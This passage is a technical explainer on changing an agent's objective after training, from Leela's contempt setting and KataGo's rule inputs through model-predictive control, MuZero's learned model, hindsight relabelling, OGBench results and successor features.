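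Leela has had an adjustable draw score since 2020. One use is Armageddon chess, a tie-break format in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the setting worked less well than the developers had hoped. It had little effect on the openings Leela chose, and White's chances of winning from the starting position were too slim in games between strong engines. A low draw score can't help Leela choose between moves whose winning chances are all close to zero.

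The 2023 version of Leela added a "contempt" setting, which accounts for the difference in strength between the players. In chess, contempt usually means avoiding draws against weaker opponents. Leela does this by changing its forecasts. If the user enters a large rating advantage for Leela, the program raises its estimated chances of winning, which is most useful in complicated positions where a weaker opponent is likely to make mistakes. The payoffs can stay the same, so the setting is closer to a change in the world model, which in a game includes assumptions about the opponent, than to a change of objective.

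With this setting, Leela played reasonably when it started without a rook and a knight, but poorly when certain bishops were missing. The developers also warn that the setting doesn't alter the policy prior, and recommend searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect. The correction also depends on the network. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) reports that a bug had weakened contempt for networks that naturally predict more draws.

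Separate forecasts hold only if both sides keep trying to win, and no choice of payoffs can remove that limit. Suppose the player in the example now wants to lose. The forecasts favor B, with a 0.35 chance of losing against 0.10 for A. But if only the opponent is trying to win, the player can lose from almost any position by giving pieces away, so the true chance of losing is close to 1 after either move. If both players want to lose, each will try to force the other to win. The network has never trained on such games, so its forecasts would not apply even if they were perfectly accurate for normal chess.

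Changing the value of a draw causes the same problem in a milder form, because a player who must win will take more risks later. The search corrects for this within its tree, where it chooses moves by the new payoff, but it still relies on the old forecasts beyond that tree. These forecasts should be most useful when good play under the new objective resembles the training games.

### Margins and rules in Go

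Go offers more outcomes to predict than chess because games end with a score. KataGo's network predicts the winner, the final margin and who will own each point on the board. Wu added the last two outputs to speed up learning, since a win or loss alone gives little information about which part of the board decided the game. He credits them and several other improvements for KataGo surpassing an earlier leading program with about a fiftieth of the computation.

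A predicted distribution of margins can also serve objectives such as "win by at least 20 points". KataGo's search makes some use of this by adding a smaller term for the margin to its estimated chance of winning. But the forecasts depend on how the players behave. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning will often give up points for safety once it is ahead, so forecasts based on its games would underestimate the margins available to a program that maximized its score.

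KataGo also takes the rules as an input. During training, Wu randomly varied the board size, the rules on repeated positions and suicide moves, and the komi, which is the number of points White receives for moving second. The komi is part of the winning condition. If Black is ahead by 5 points on the board, it wins with a komi of 4.5 and loses with a komi of 7.5. Like the corridor's conditioned policy, one KataGo network can switch between such conditions at run time because it has trained on a range of them. Nearly all similar programs of the time had a fixed board size and fixed rules.

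A program can play badly under a rule even when it receives that rule as an input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo. In one attack, KataGo passed and let the game end while enemy stones remained inside territory it had surrounded. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but the computer scored the board as it stood, and KataGo lost. KataGo had trained under those scoring rules, though its developer estimated that they made up only a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent counting closely related versions. The opponent had searched for positions that KataGo misjudged, so the defeats are weak evidence of its average strength under those rules. But they show that KataGo could misjudge a position in which the scoring rule decided the winner, even though it had been given the correct rule.

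## Can a learned world model serve a reward it was never trained on?

The programs described so far mostly search with rules written by people. Nobody can write complete rules for a robot hand in a cluttered kitchen, so many systems learn a world model from recorded experience instead. If the model predicts only what follows from each action, a planner can score those predictions with any reward, including one nobody had thought of during training. Experiments show that this can work, and it works best when the data covers the situations that matter under the new reward and the rewards come soon enough to fall within the planner's lookahead. There is less reason to expect this to work with models like MuZero's, which learn to predict only reward and things derived from it.

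### Model-predictive control

The usual way to act on such a model is model-predictive control, which Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, trace back to the late 1960s. Engineers have used it to run chemical plants, steer vehicles and control humanoid robots. The controller repeats five steps:

1. It estimates the current state. With a learned model, this usually means that a network called an encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers.
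2. It generates many candidate action sequences of a fixed length, called the horizon.
3. It runs the model forward to predict where each sequence leads.
4. It scores each predicted path by the objective.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again.

Each new plan starts from a fresh observation, which limits the effect of a wrong prediction. The objective appears only in step 4, usually as a function that the controller tries to minimize.

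Howell and colleagues built a free program, MuJoCo MPC, that does this with a physics simulator as its world model. People wrote the simulator by hand, so nothing about the physics has to be learned. The simplest of its planners adds random noise to the current plan to make variations, simulates them all and keeps the best. The cost is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁n₁(r₁) + w₂n₂(r₂) + …

Each r is the difference between a quantity and its target, such as a robot's height minus the desired height. The function n turns that difference into a penalty, and the weight w sets how much the penalty counts. A user can change the weights and targets while the simulation runs and see the robot's behaviour change at once.

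In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to set the weights and targets in a reward function. Given an instruction such as "make the robot stand upright on two back feet", GPT-4 first described the motion in words and then turned the description into code that set those values. MuJoCo MPC then computed the movements. The system reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a human-like hand, against 50 per cent for a version in which GPT-4 could only call ready-made skills such as "close the hand".

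The system switched tasks at run time without any training. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with controllers built for each task, so the 90 per cent figure measures how many objectives it could handle, not how much performance it retained on each. GPT-4 also had to build every reward from a fixed list of terms, and the design didn't allow rewards that change over time.

### Changing the cost in a learned model

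*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with a learned model. The system, PLDM, trains on recordings of images and actions that contain no rewards. An encoder h turns each image s into a vector, and a predictor f takes a vector and an action and outputs the next vector. Training brings each prediction close to the encoding of the image that came next. Extra training terms stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector, which would make prediction trivial.

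To reach the state shown in a goal image s_g, the planner looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{H−1} with the lowest value of

Cost = Σ ‖h(s_g) − f(ẑ_t, a_t)‖, summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here H is the horizon, ẑ₀ is the encoding of the current image, and each later ẑ is the predictor's output from the previous step. The cost is the sum of the distances between the goal and each predicted state. A new goal changes only h(s_g). A new kind of task changes the formula but leaves the encoder and predictor unchanged.

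Suppose the model predicts that plan A will pass through states at distances 4, 3 and 2 from the goal, and plan B through states at distances 6, 7 and 8. The planner minimizes the sum of the distances, so it picks A, with a sum of 9, over B, with 21. If somebody puts a minus sign in front of the sum, the model's predictions stay the same, but the values become −9 and −21, so the planner picks B, which leads away from the original goal.

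Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five other methods on 23 datasets from two simple navigation worlds. Four of the methods were goal-conditioned, which means they train a policy that takes the goal as an input. The fifth, HILP, learns a map on which distance reflects the number of steps between states, and a policy that can head in any direction on that map. In the first world, a dot had 200 steps to get from one room to a random point in another through a single door. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over three training runs.

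| Method | Good data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC (goal-conditioned) | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| CRL (goal-conditioned) | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL (goal-conditioned) | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL (goal-conditioned) | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6 | 34.4 |

PLDM, the planner, came last when trained on good data. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from recordings of efficient routes because it learns how the world works rather than how to act in it. When the recordings never crossed the doorway, PLDM's success rate fell by more than half. It still had the second-highest average, after HILP, but its lead over HIQL was smaller than HIQL's variation between training runs. HILP's perfect score shows that a system doesn't need to plan with a model to join up routes it has only seen in pieces.

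PLDM did best with scarce data, succeeding almost half the time after training on a few thousand steps instead of 3 million. It also did best in the second world, where the researchers trained each method on 5 to 40 mazes and tested it on new ones. Even with five training mazes, PLDM could navigate unfamiliar layouts, while the other methods did worse the more a layout differed from those in training. On a single fixed maze, all six methods had succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. These tests changed the environment but not the kind of objective, since the task was still to reach a given point.

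One test changed the objective to escaping a second dot that chased the first. The researchers gave the models trained on good data the chaser's position as the goal, then reversed the sign of PLDM's cost and the direction HILP travels on its map. The four goal-conditioned policies couldn't be tested because they had no way to represent an instruction to stay away from a position. To succeed, the chased dot had to stay at least 1.4 pixels from the chaser for 100 steps. With no additional training, PLDM escaped more often than HILP and ended further from the chaser.

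This swap happened at run time and reversed the objective the researchers had used in every earlier test. PLDM had an advantage, though, because its model was never trained on any objective and so had none to unlearn. The cost function also assumes the chaser stands still during each plan, so PLDM had to replan at every step to account for the chaser's movement. The researchers didn't train a policy specifically for escaping, so there is no baseline for measuring how much performance PLDM retained.

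PLDM's flexibility made it slower. It took 13.44 seconds to compute an episode, while GCIQL, which only runs a trained policy, took 0.12 seconds. Sobal and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple navigation, so the results may not carry over to physical robots.

In 2025, Meta applied much the same method to real robot arms with V-JEPA 2-AC. Its encoder came from a large model trained on internet video, and its predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings without rewards. The planner compared predicted states with a goal image, as PLDM does. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. The goals were new, but all of them required the arm to make the scene match a picture. None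 required it to avoid something or to trade speed against safety, so the results are stronger evidence about new goals than about new reward functions in general.

### Training a new policy inside an old model

A world model can also stand in for the real world while a new policy trains. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in Plan2Explore, an agent that collects its data before anyone gives it a task.

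During exploration, five small networks predict the outcome of each action. Their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations and converge once the networks have enough data, so the agent uses the amount of difference as a temporary reward, which draws it towards parts of the world that its model doesn't cover yet. The researchers then supply a real reward function, which the system applies to the stored recordings to train a reward predictor. It then trains a new policy and value function on experience simulated by the world model, without taking another step in the environment.

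Sekar and colleagues call the result "zero-shot" because the agent collects no new data for the task. But it trains a new policy, so this is a build-time swap in which only the data and the world model carry over. They tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. It averaged 564 points, about 81 per cent of the 695 scored by Dreamer, a similar agent that had the task's reward from the start. An agent whose data came from random actions still averaged 342, about 49 per cent of Dreamer's score.

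Scores varied widely by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop, by 433 to 337, but scored only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. A little experience with the task narrowed the gap. On eight of the tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644 points after 1,000 episodes of exploration and 150 with the reward. Dreamer, which received the reward in all 1,150 episodes, averaged 700.

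Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also trains its policy in imagination. It learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, and it obtained diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, in 0.7 per cent of its attempts. Its developers tested it on tasks whose rewards were already part of its training, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle a new reward.

### What MuZero's model leaves out

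PLDM's predictor learns to match encodings of whole images, while MuZero's model learns only what helps it choose actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third computes a policy and a value from each hidden state. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to plan.

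Training takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the model through the same actions for K steps and adds up the errors:

loss = Σ [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ], summed from k = 0 to K

Another loss term keeps the weights small. As in AlphaZero, the value and policy targets depend on the reward, so the objective affects every part of the training signal.

MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, which means that, from the same real state, a path through the model brings the same total reward as the corresponding path in the real environment. The model's hidden state need not match the true state. This training was enough for MuZero to equal AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and to set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

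But such a model could fail after the reward is swapped. Suppose each cell in the corridor from the first section has a lamp that the agent can switch on or off, and the only reward is for reaching cell 5. A value-equivalent model can leave out the lamps because they never affect the reward. If the engineer then rewards the agent for switching on the lamp in cell 2, the hidden state may contain nothing that the new reward function could use, in which case more search wouldn't help.

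In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to reconstruct game images from MuZero's hidden states and found that the hidden states lose detail. In the game Chaser, the hidden state recorded the player's position precisely for the current step but not for five steps into an imagined future. When MuZero itself was also trained to reconstruct images, it could keep track of the position.

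*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model's predictions directly. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (a pole-balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For each agent, they compared the total reward its model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually produced. The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps but got worse over five or ten, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were also worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

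He et al. then tested whether a search could find good actions using the model alone. They replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model and gave every action the same prior probability. This search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the trained policy prior, planning chose better actions than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

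None of these tests changed the reward, so they don't show how much performance MuZero would lose if it changed. They do give a reason to expect problems, because a new reward will often require actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least accurate about those actions. A new reward that can be earned through familiar behaviour might cause few problems. The tests also measured errors in predicting the old reward, so they don't show whether the hidden states contain the information needed to predict a new one.

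Anand and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing new surroundings with new tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, MuZero trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. It averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best), compared with 0.36 for a similar agent without a model. Training MuZero to predict its own future hidden states as well raised its average to 0.64.

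New tasks were much harder. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero trained on either 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted others without further training:

| Training tasks | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | New tasks, agent without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| 45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 10.8% |

Learning to reconstruct images, which had helped in Procgen, made almost no difference on the new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that the data was too closely tied to the training tasks and that the model may have over-represented features that mattered for those tasks.

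The low scores can't be attributed entirely to the world model, however, because MuZero's planner didn't receive the new reward function. It still searched with the reward and value predictions it had learned from the old tasks, and had to infer what to do from its observations. A cleaner test would keep the model and give the planner the correct new reward, as Sobal and colleagues did with the chaser.

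### Why a good planner can still choose bad plans

As in the corridor, an agent's old objective determines which data it collects. Sekar and colleagues had Dreamer collect data only while it learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used that data to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. All three did about as badly as policies trained on data from random actions. Dreamer ran forward very well, so its original score would not have predicted these failures. Plan2Explore's data was good enough for all four tasks.

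Gaps in the data become more dangerous when a planner searches for the highest score, because the plan it finds may be one that the model overrates. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a familiar plan is worth 70. Some unfamiliar plans are each worth 50, but the model's predictions for them have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the planner considers 10 of these unfamiliar plans, there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least one will look better than the familiar plan. If it considers 1,000, this is practically certain, and the highest prediction will typically be about 82. A longer search therefore makes the planner more likely to choose a plan worth 50 over one worth 70, even though the model's predictions are right on average.

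Researchers call this model exploitation. Continued training can correct it, because the agent tries the overrated plan, gets less reward than predicted and adds the result to the data. After a run-time swap, the model stays as it is, so the planner can make the same mistake every time.

MuZero's policy prior partly protects its search from the model's errors. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's errors along simulated paths were smaller when the search used the trained prior than when it gave every action equal probability, because the prior kept the search close to familiar actions. But after the reward is swapped, the prior is as outdated here as it is in game search. If an engineer keeps it, the search may never find the actions that the new reward calls for. Removing it lets the search enter regions where the model is unreliable. A planner could instead penalize disagreement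 between several models, which Plan2Explore rewards, but this would also discourage it from trying anything unfamiliar.

Hand-written models can have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that MuJoCo MPC produced fast, dexterous movements in simulation that real hardware couldn't perform. Before using the system on a real arm, they added a cost term that favoured slow, steady motion.

Even a perfect model leaves a planner with a limited horizon, so many planners add a value function V at the end of each predicted path, as game-playing programs do:

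score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^{H−1}r_H + γ^H V(s_H)

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and γ is 0.99, so the discounted total is 100. A planner with a horizon of 20 steps gets about 18 of this from the predicted rewards and the other 82 from V. If V is outdated, most of the score can therefore still reflect the old objective. Without V, the planner ignores everything beyond step 20. Howell and colleagues note that planners with short horizons easily get stuck on plans that look good only in the short term, and they recommend using a value function to prevent this. Learning a new value function takes training, as in Plan2Explore, unless the system has already learned to estimate values for many rewards.

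A cost that changes at every step can partly replace the value function. PLDM's distance to the goal does this, since it usually falls as the dot gets closer. Without such guidance, a planner can fail even when the reward describes the task correctly. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, when GPT-4 had to write the reward code without first describing the motion, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out a reward for moving the hand towards the handle. The planner didn't look far enough ahead to find that reaching for the handle would lead to the reward. V-JEPA 2-AC's developers dealt with the same problem by breaking each pick-and-place task into steps and giving the arm a goal image for each, so the planner only had to get from one image to the next. The images showed the object first in the gripper, then near its destination and finally in place.

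## Can one network learn to reach any goal?

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), chooses its action a directly from the current state s and the goal g, without planning through a world model. One such network can learn to reach a huge number of goals, including some that never came up in training, and switching between them at run time takes almost no work. But the engineer first has to train it across the whole family of goals. These networks do best on goals similar to those in training, and much worse when a goal is far away or requires a long combination of familiar steps. They also usually have no input for objectives other than reaching a goal, such as keeping away from something.

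### A value function that takes a goal

An ordinary value function V(s) covers one objective. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) extended it to V(s, g), which estimates the total future reward from state s when the agent's goal is g. "Universal" means that the function accepts any goal in a chosen set. A second version, Q(s, a, g), rates each action a, so an agent can pick the best action for g without a world model.

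The five-cell corridor shows why values for one goal can help predict values for another. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving at the goal, four of the correct values are:

| | Goal: cell 4 | Goal: cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From cell 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| From cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Each value is the product of one number for the starting cell (0.9 for cell 1, 1 for cell 2) and one for the goal (0.9 for cell 4, 0.81 for cell 5). Anyone who knew this pattern could work out the 0.729 from the other three values if it were missing.

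Schaul and colleagues did the same with larger tables, which had a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found a short list of numbers for each state and each goal, so that multiplying a state's list by a goal's list entry by entry and adding the products gave roughly the value in the table. They then trained one network to compute a state's list from its description, and another to do the same for goals. This method learned about ten times faster than training on the values directly.

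The researchers first removed some values from the table, and found that the method could fill in the value for a state and goal that had never appeared together. They then trained networks on half of the possible goals in Lava World, a small maze with deadly blocks, and tested them on the other half. The policies were useful on the new goals, though not perfect. In a maze with four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three of the rooms could also reach goals in the fourth.

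The fourth room wasn't entirely new, however. The network had seen the room's cells as starting points, and it used the same features to describe states and goals. In these experiments, the researchers also supplied the correct values for the training goals, which an agent normally has to learn from experience. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, note that this kind of generalisation relies on the network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions. It should therefore be most reliable when the new goal lies among the training goals.

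### Turning failures into successes

A goal-conditioned agent that learns from experience has a problem at the start of training. If it gets a reward only for reaching its goal, and it almost never reaches it, it has almost nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved this by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Their method works as follows:

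1. The agent receives a starting state and a goal g, makes an attempt and records every step.
2. The program stores each step together with g and the reward it earned under g.
3. The program picks a state g′ that the agent actually reached. It stores the same steps again with g′ as the goal, and recalculates the rewards.
4. The network trains on a mixture of the original steps and the relabelled ones.

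The copies are valid because a goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn about one goal from actions chosen for another. The program also needs a way to work out which goal a given state satisfies.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a bit-flipping task. The state and the goal are each a row of n zeros and ones, and each action flips one bit. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the row has four bits, the agent starts at 0000, and its goal is 1111. It flips the second bit, the fourth, the second again and then the first, and ends at 1001, having received −1 at every step. In the relabelled copy, the goal is 1001 and the last flip reaches it, so the network can learn that flipping the first bit gets from 0001 to 1001.

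Forty bits have 2⁴⁰ possible states, about 1.1 trillion. A random attempt of 40 flips visits at most 41 of them, so its chance of reaching the goal is at best 1 in 27 billion. Without relabelling, the agent would practically never see a reward other than −1. Relabelling makes every attempt an example of success by treating the state it ended in as the goal.

In the experiment, a standard algorithm called DQN solved the task without relabelling only up to 13 bits, where a random attempt has at best about a 1 in 600 chance of success. With relabelling, it easily solved the task up to 50 bits. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) reports a similar pattern for a different algorithm, which learned well with or without hindsight at 8 bits but benefited from it at 16.

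There are about a quadrillion possible goals with 50 bits, so nearly every test goal must have been new to the network. This generalisation is numerically impressive, but the task has a very simple solution. A network can reach every goal if it learns to compare each bit with the goal and flip those that differ.

The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target position, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. For the pick-up task, though, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper. A reward based on the distance to the target failed on every task, with or without relabelling, and in some of those runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

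The policy for picking up the box, which was trained in a simulator, also worked on a real robot. It succeeded in two of five attempts at first, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre added to its observations. Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

The target can be moved without retraining the policy, but training took at least 160,000 practice attempts with varied targets. When the task was to pick up the box, all the targets lay above a 30-centimetre square, at heights between 10 and 45 centimetres. The results therefore show that the policy could handle new positions within that region, but not whether it could handle positions outside it. The arm learned more slowly when every attempt had the same target than when the targets varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when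 only one matters.

Relabelling works best in moderation. The arm's performance fell when the program stored more than eight relabelled copies for each original step. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) reports the same trade-off after adding relabelling to an AlphaZero-style search. The agent struggled to learn from rare rewards when it had too few relabelled samples, but too many made it forget earlier experience and become less stable.

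### Contrastive learning and very deep networks

Contrastive methods take the idea of relabelling further and need no reward at all. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, use one that trains two networks together. The first turns a state and action into a vector, and the second turns a possible goal into a vector. Training brings the vectors together if the goal is a state that came later in the same recording, and pushes them apart if it came from a different recording. In effect, the networks learn to pick the real future state out of a line-up:

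loss = −log( e^f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ e^f(s, a, g) )

Here g⁺ is the real future state, the sum covers all the states in the line-up, and f is a score that rises as the vectors get closer. Suppose f is minus the distance between them, the real future state is at distance 1, and the other two states are at distance 3. The formula then gives the real future state a probability of about 79 per cent, and training raises this. A policy network learns to choose the actions that score highest for whatever goal it receives.

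Networks for this kind of task usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues tried up to 1,024, and measured how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Compared with four layers, networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times higher on tasks with a robot arm, and over 50 times higher on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The improvement often came in sudden jumps. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall that was in the way.

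The researchers also tested whether the networks could combine short journeys into longer ones, an ability called stitching. They trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then gave it goals that were further away. Networks with 4 layers could reach only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. Networks with 64 layers did much better and sometimes reached the hardest goal, at the far end of a 6-unit route. Wang and colleagues describe this as partial stitching. It is evidence that a larger network can reach more distant swapped-in goals, though so far only up to about twice the training distance.

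Depth didn't help when the data was poor. In one experiment, a deep network and a shallow one learned from the same data. The deep one did much better when a deep network had collected the data, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it and explored less of the environment. The benefits of depth also largely disappeared when agents learned from fixed datasets and couldn't collect new data. In preliminary tests of this kind, four-layer networks often had the highest success rates.

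### How far away can the goal be?

Those fixed datasets came from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 85 datasets of recorded behaviour without rewards. They cover simulated robots in mazes, a robot arm that handles objects, and a drawing task. An agent trains on the recordings and then attempts five test goals for each dataset. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three of the six methods tested. CRL is a contrastive method, while GCIQL estimates the value of the best possible behaviour for each goal. HIQL does that too, but uses one policy to pick an intermediate state and another to reach it.

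| Task | GCIQL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 71 | 95 | 96 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 16 | 65 |
| Medium maze, short recordings only | 29 | 53 | 94 |
| Giant maze, short recordings only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Moving one cube | 68 | 19 | 15 |
| Rearranging two cubes | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| Rearranging three cubes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Puzzle with 9 buttons | 95 | 3 | 12 |
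| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Distance alone greatly reduces success rates. The first two rows both use recordings of long journeys between random points, but the giant maze has much longer routes. HIQL's success rate falls from 96 to 65 per cent, and GCIQL's from 71 to 0. A walking humanoid is even harder to control, and the best method reached only 12 per cent of its goals in the giant maze.

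Combining recordings is also hard over long distances. In the rows marked "short recordings only", no recording covers more than four cells of the maze, so the agent has to join as many as eight recordings. HIQL almost always succeeds in the medium maze but hardly ever in the giant one. CRL's performance drops more than HIQL's in the medium maze, probably because CRL learns where the recorded behaviour led rather than where the best behaviour could lead.

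Some stitching happens even when the network isn't directly trained to do it. Park and colleagues found that policies usually learned best when each training goal came from later in the same recording, even on tasks that required combining several recordings. They find this unsatisfying because the agent's success then depends on the network generalising in ways that nobody fully understands.

The puzzles show that the number of possible goals isn't the main difficulty. The lights in the 24-button puzzle have about 17 million possible arrangements, far fewer than the quadrillion states of the 50-bit task, yet the best method solves the puzzle only 12 per cent of the time. One reason is that each button also switches the lights next to it, so the agent can't just press every button whose light is wrong. The agent also has to press the buttons with a robot arm and learn from a fixed set of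 recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

The range of the data matters at least as much as its quality. On the simplest cube task, the success rate dropped from 99 to 6 per cent when the recordings came from an expert whose actions had no random variation. Random variation made the expert err and correct itself, which apparently taught the agent what to do in situations that a perfect demonstration never reaches.

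Scores for a single goal can also be misleading. On one fixed goal in an older version of the large maze, GCIQL succeeded 64 per cent of the time on one dataset and QRL, another of the six methods, 37 per cent. With five goals and new recordings, QRL succeeded 75 per cent of the time and GCIQL 34 per cent. The reversal can't be attributed to the goals alone, because the recordings changed too, but a method that does well on one goal still needs testing on others.

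These success rates don't measure retained performance. Measuring it would require training a separate network for each test goal on the same data. OGBench has single-goal versions of its tasks, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses them. But those versions add rewards to the data and test algorithms designed to maximize a single reward, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the success rates above.

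### Objectives that aren't target states

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) treats goal-conditioned learning as a special case in which every task is to reach some state. In OGBench, the goal is a complete state, so a user who wants a drawer opened must also specify positions for the arm and every other object, even if they don't care where those end up. The benchmark's success test may check only some of these positions, but the network receives them all. An OGBench variant gives the network only the relevant details, but somebody has to decide in advance which details those are.

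Avoiding a state is harder to express. Suppose a robot is in the middle of the left side of a 3×3 grid, its goal is the middle of the right side, and the centre cell is dangerous. A policy trained to reach its goal in the fewest steps goes straight through the centre. The user could guide the robot around it by setting the top left corner, the top right corner and then the final cell as successive goals. But the user would have planned that route, so the robot's success would be weak evidence of the policy's own competence. Sobal and colleagues also left goal-conditioned policies out of their chase test because there is no direct way to ask them to avoid something.

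The goal "keep moving at 2 metres per second" doesn't describe a single complete state, because the robot's position keeps changing. If the goal is instead a state with a particular position and speed, the robot can reach it once and stop. OGBench ends each attempt as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so learning what to do afterwards wouldn't improve the agent's score.

Some of these limits come from the choice of training goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal more broadly, as any yes-or-no test of a state. An engineer could therefore include "the speed is 2 metres per second" or "the robot is not in the centre cell" among the training goals. If attempts continued after the agent passed the test, and the agent lost a point for every step that failed it, the agent would learn to keep passing it. But a network that had only learned to reach positions could not take on these new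 kinds of goal without more training.

A yes-or-no test still can't express how much one aim matters compared with another. Values for separate goals can help if the agent only has to choose one of them. If goal A is worth three times as much as goal B, the user can multiply the network's value for A by three, compare it with the value for B, and send the agent to the goal with the higher result. Adding the values together can mislead the agent when it can't reach all the goals. Suppose turning left leads to a fork where the agent can go on to A or B but not both, and turning right leads to C. After allowing for the delay, A and B are worth 0.6 each and C is worth 0.9. An agent that adds the values gets 1.2 for turning left, so it turns left and receives only 0.6.

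The mistake arises because each value is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that goal, while a value for the combined objective would have to account for the choice at the fork. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that a conditioned network can also take an encoded reward function as input instead of a goal. Its training then has to cover a range of reward functions rather than target states.

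## Can one network learn to maximise any reward?

One network can learn to maximise any reward only in an idealised case. A reward function can give a different number to every state, so a network that accepts any reward as input needs a compact way to encode it. The usual solution is to separate what a policy will bring about from how much each result is worth, which an ordinary value function combines. If the network learns in advance what policies will bring about, a user can specify what the results are worth at run time. The network then needs no planning or further training, and on some simulated tasks it does nearly as well as an agent trained for the new reward. However, real networks can encode only a limited range of rewards, and they can pursue those only through behaviour they learned from their data.

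### Counting results before pricing them

Suppose an office robot delivers coffee and mail. At each step, a list φ of two features records what it has just delivered: (1, 0) for a coffee, (0, 1) for a letter. A reward function is a weighted sum of these features if

r = φ · w = w₁ × coffee + w₂ × mail

The weights w work like prices. A policy's successor features, ψ, are the totals it can expect to deliver from now on, with the usual discount for delay:

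ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

Here a is the first action, and the robot follows the policy after that. The prices are the same at every step, so the expected return is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose policy A has ψ = (3, 0) in the present state and policy B has ψ = (1, 2). Their values under three rewards are:

| Weights (coffee, mail) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
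| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 1 |

The last reward penalises coffee. A few multiplications show that B is the better policy for this reward, even if neither policy was trained on it. But B still delivers one coffee, so a policy that delivered only mail might do better than both.

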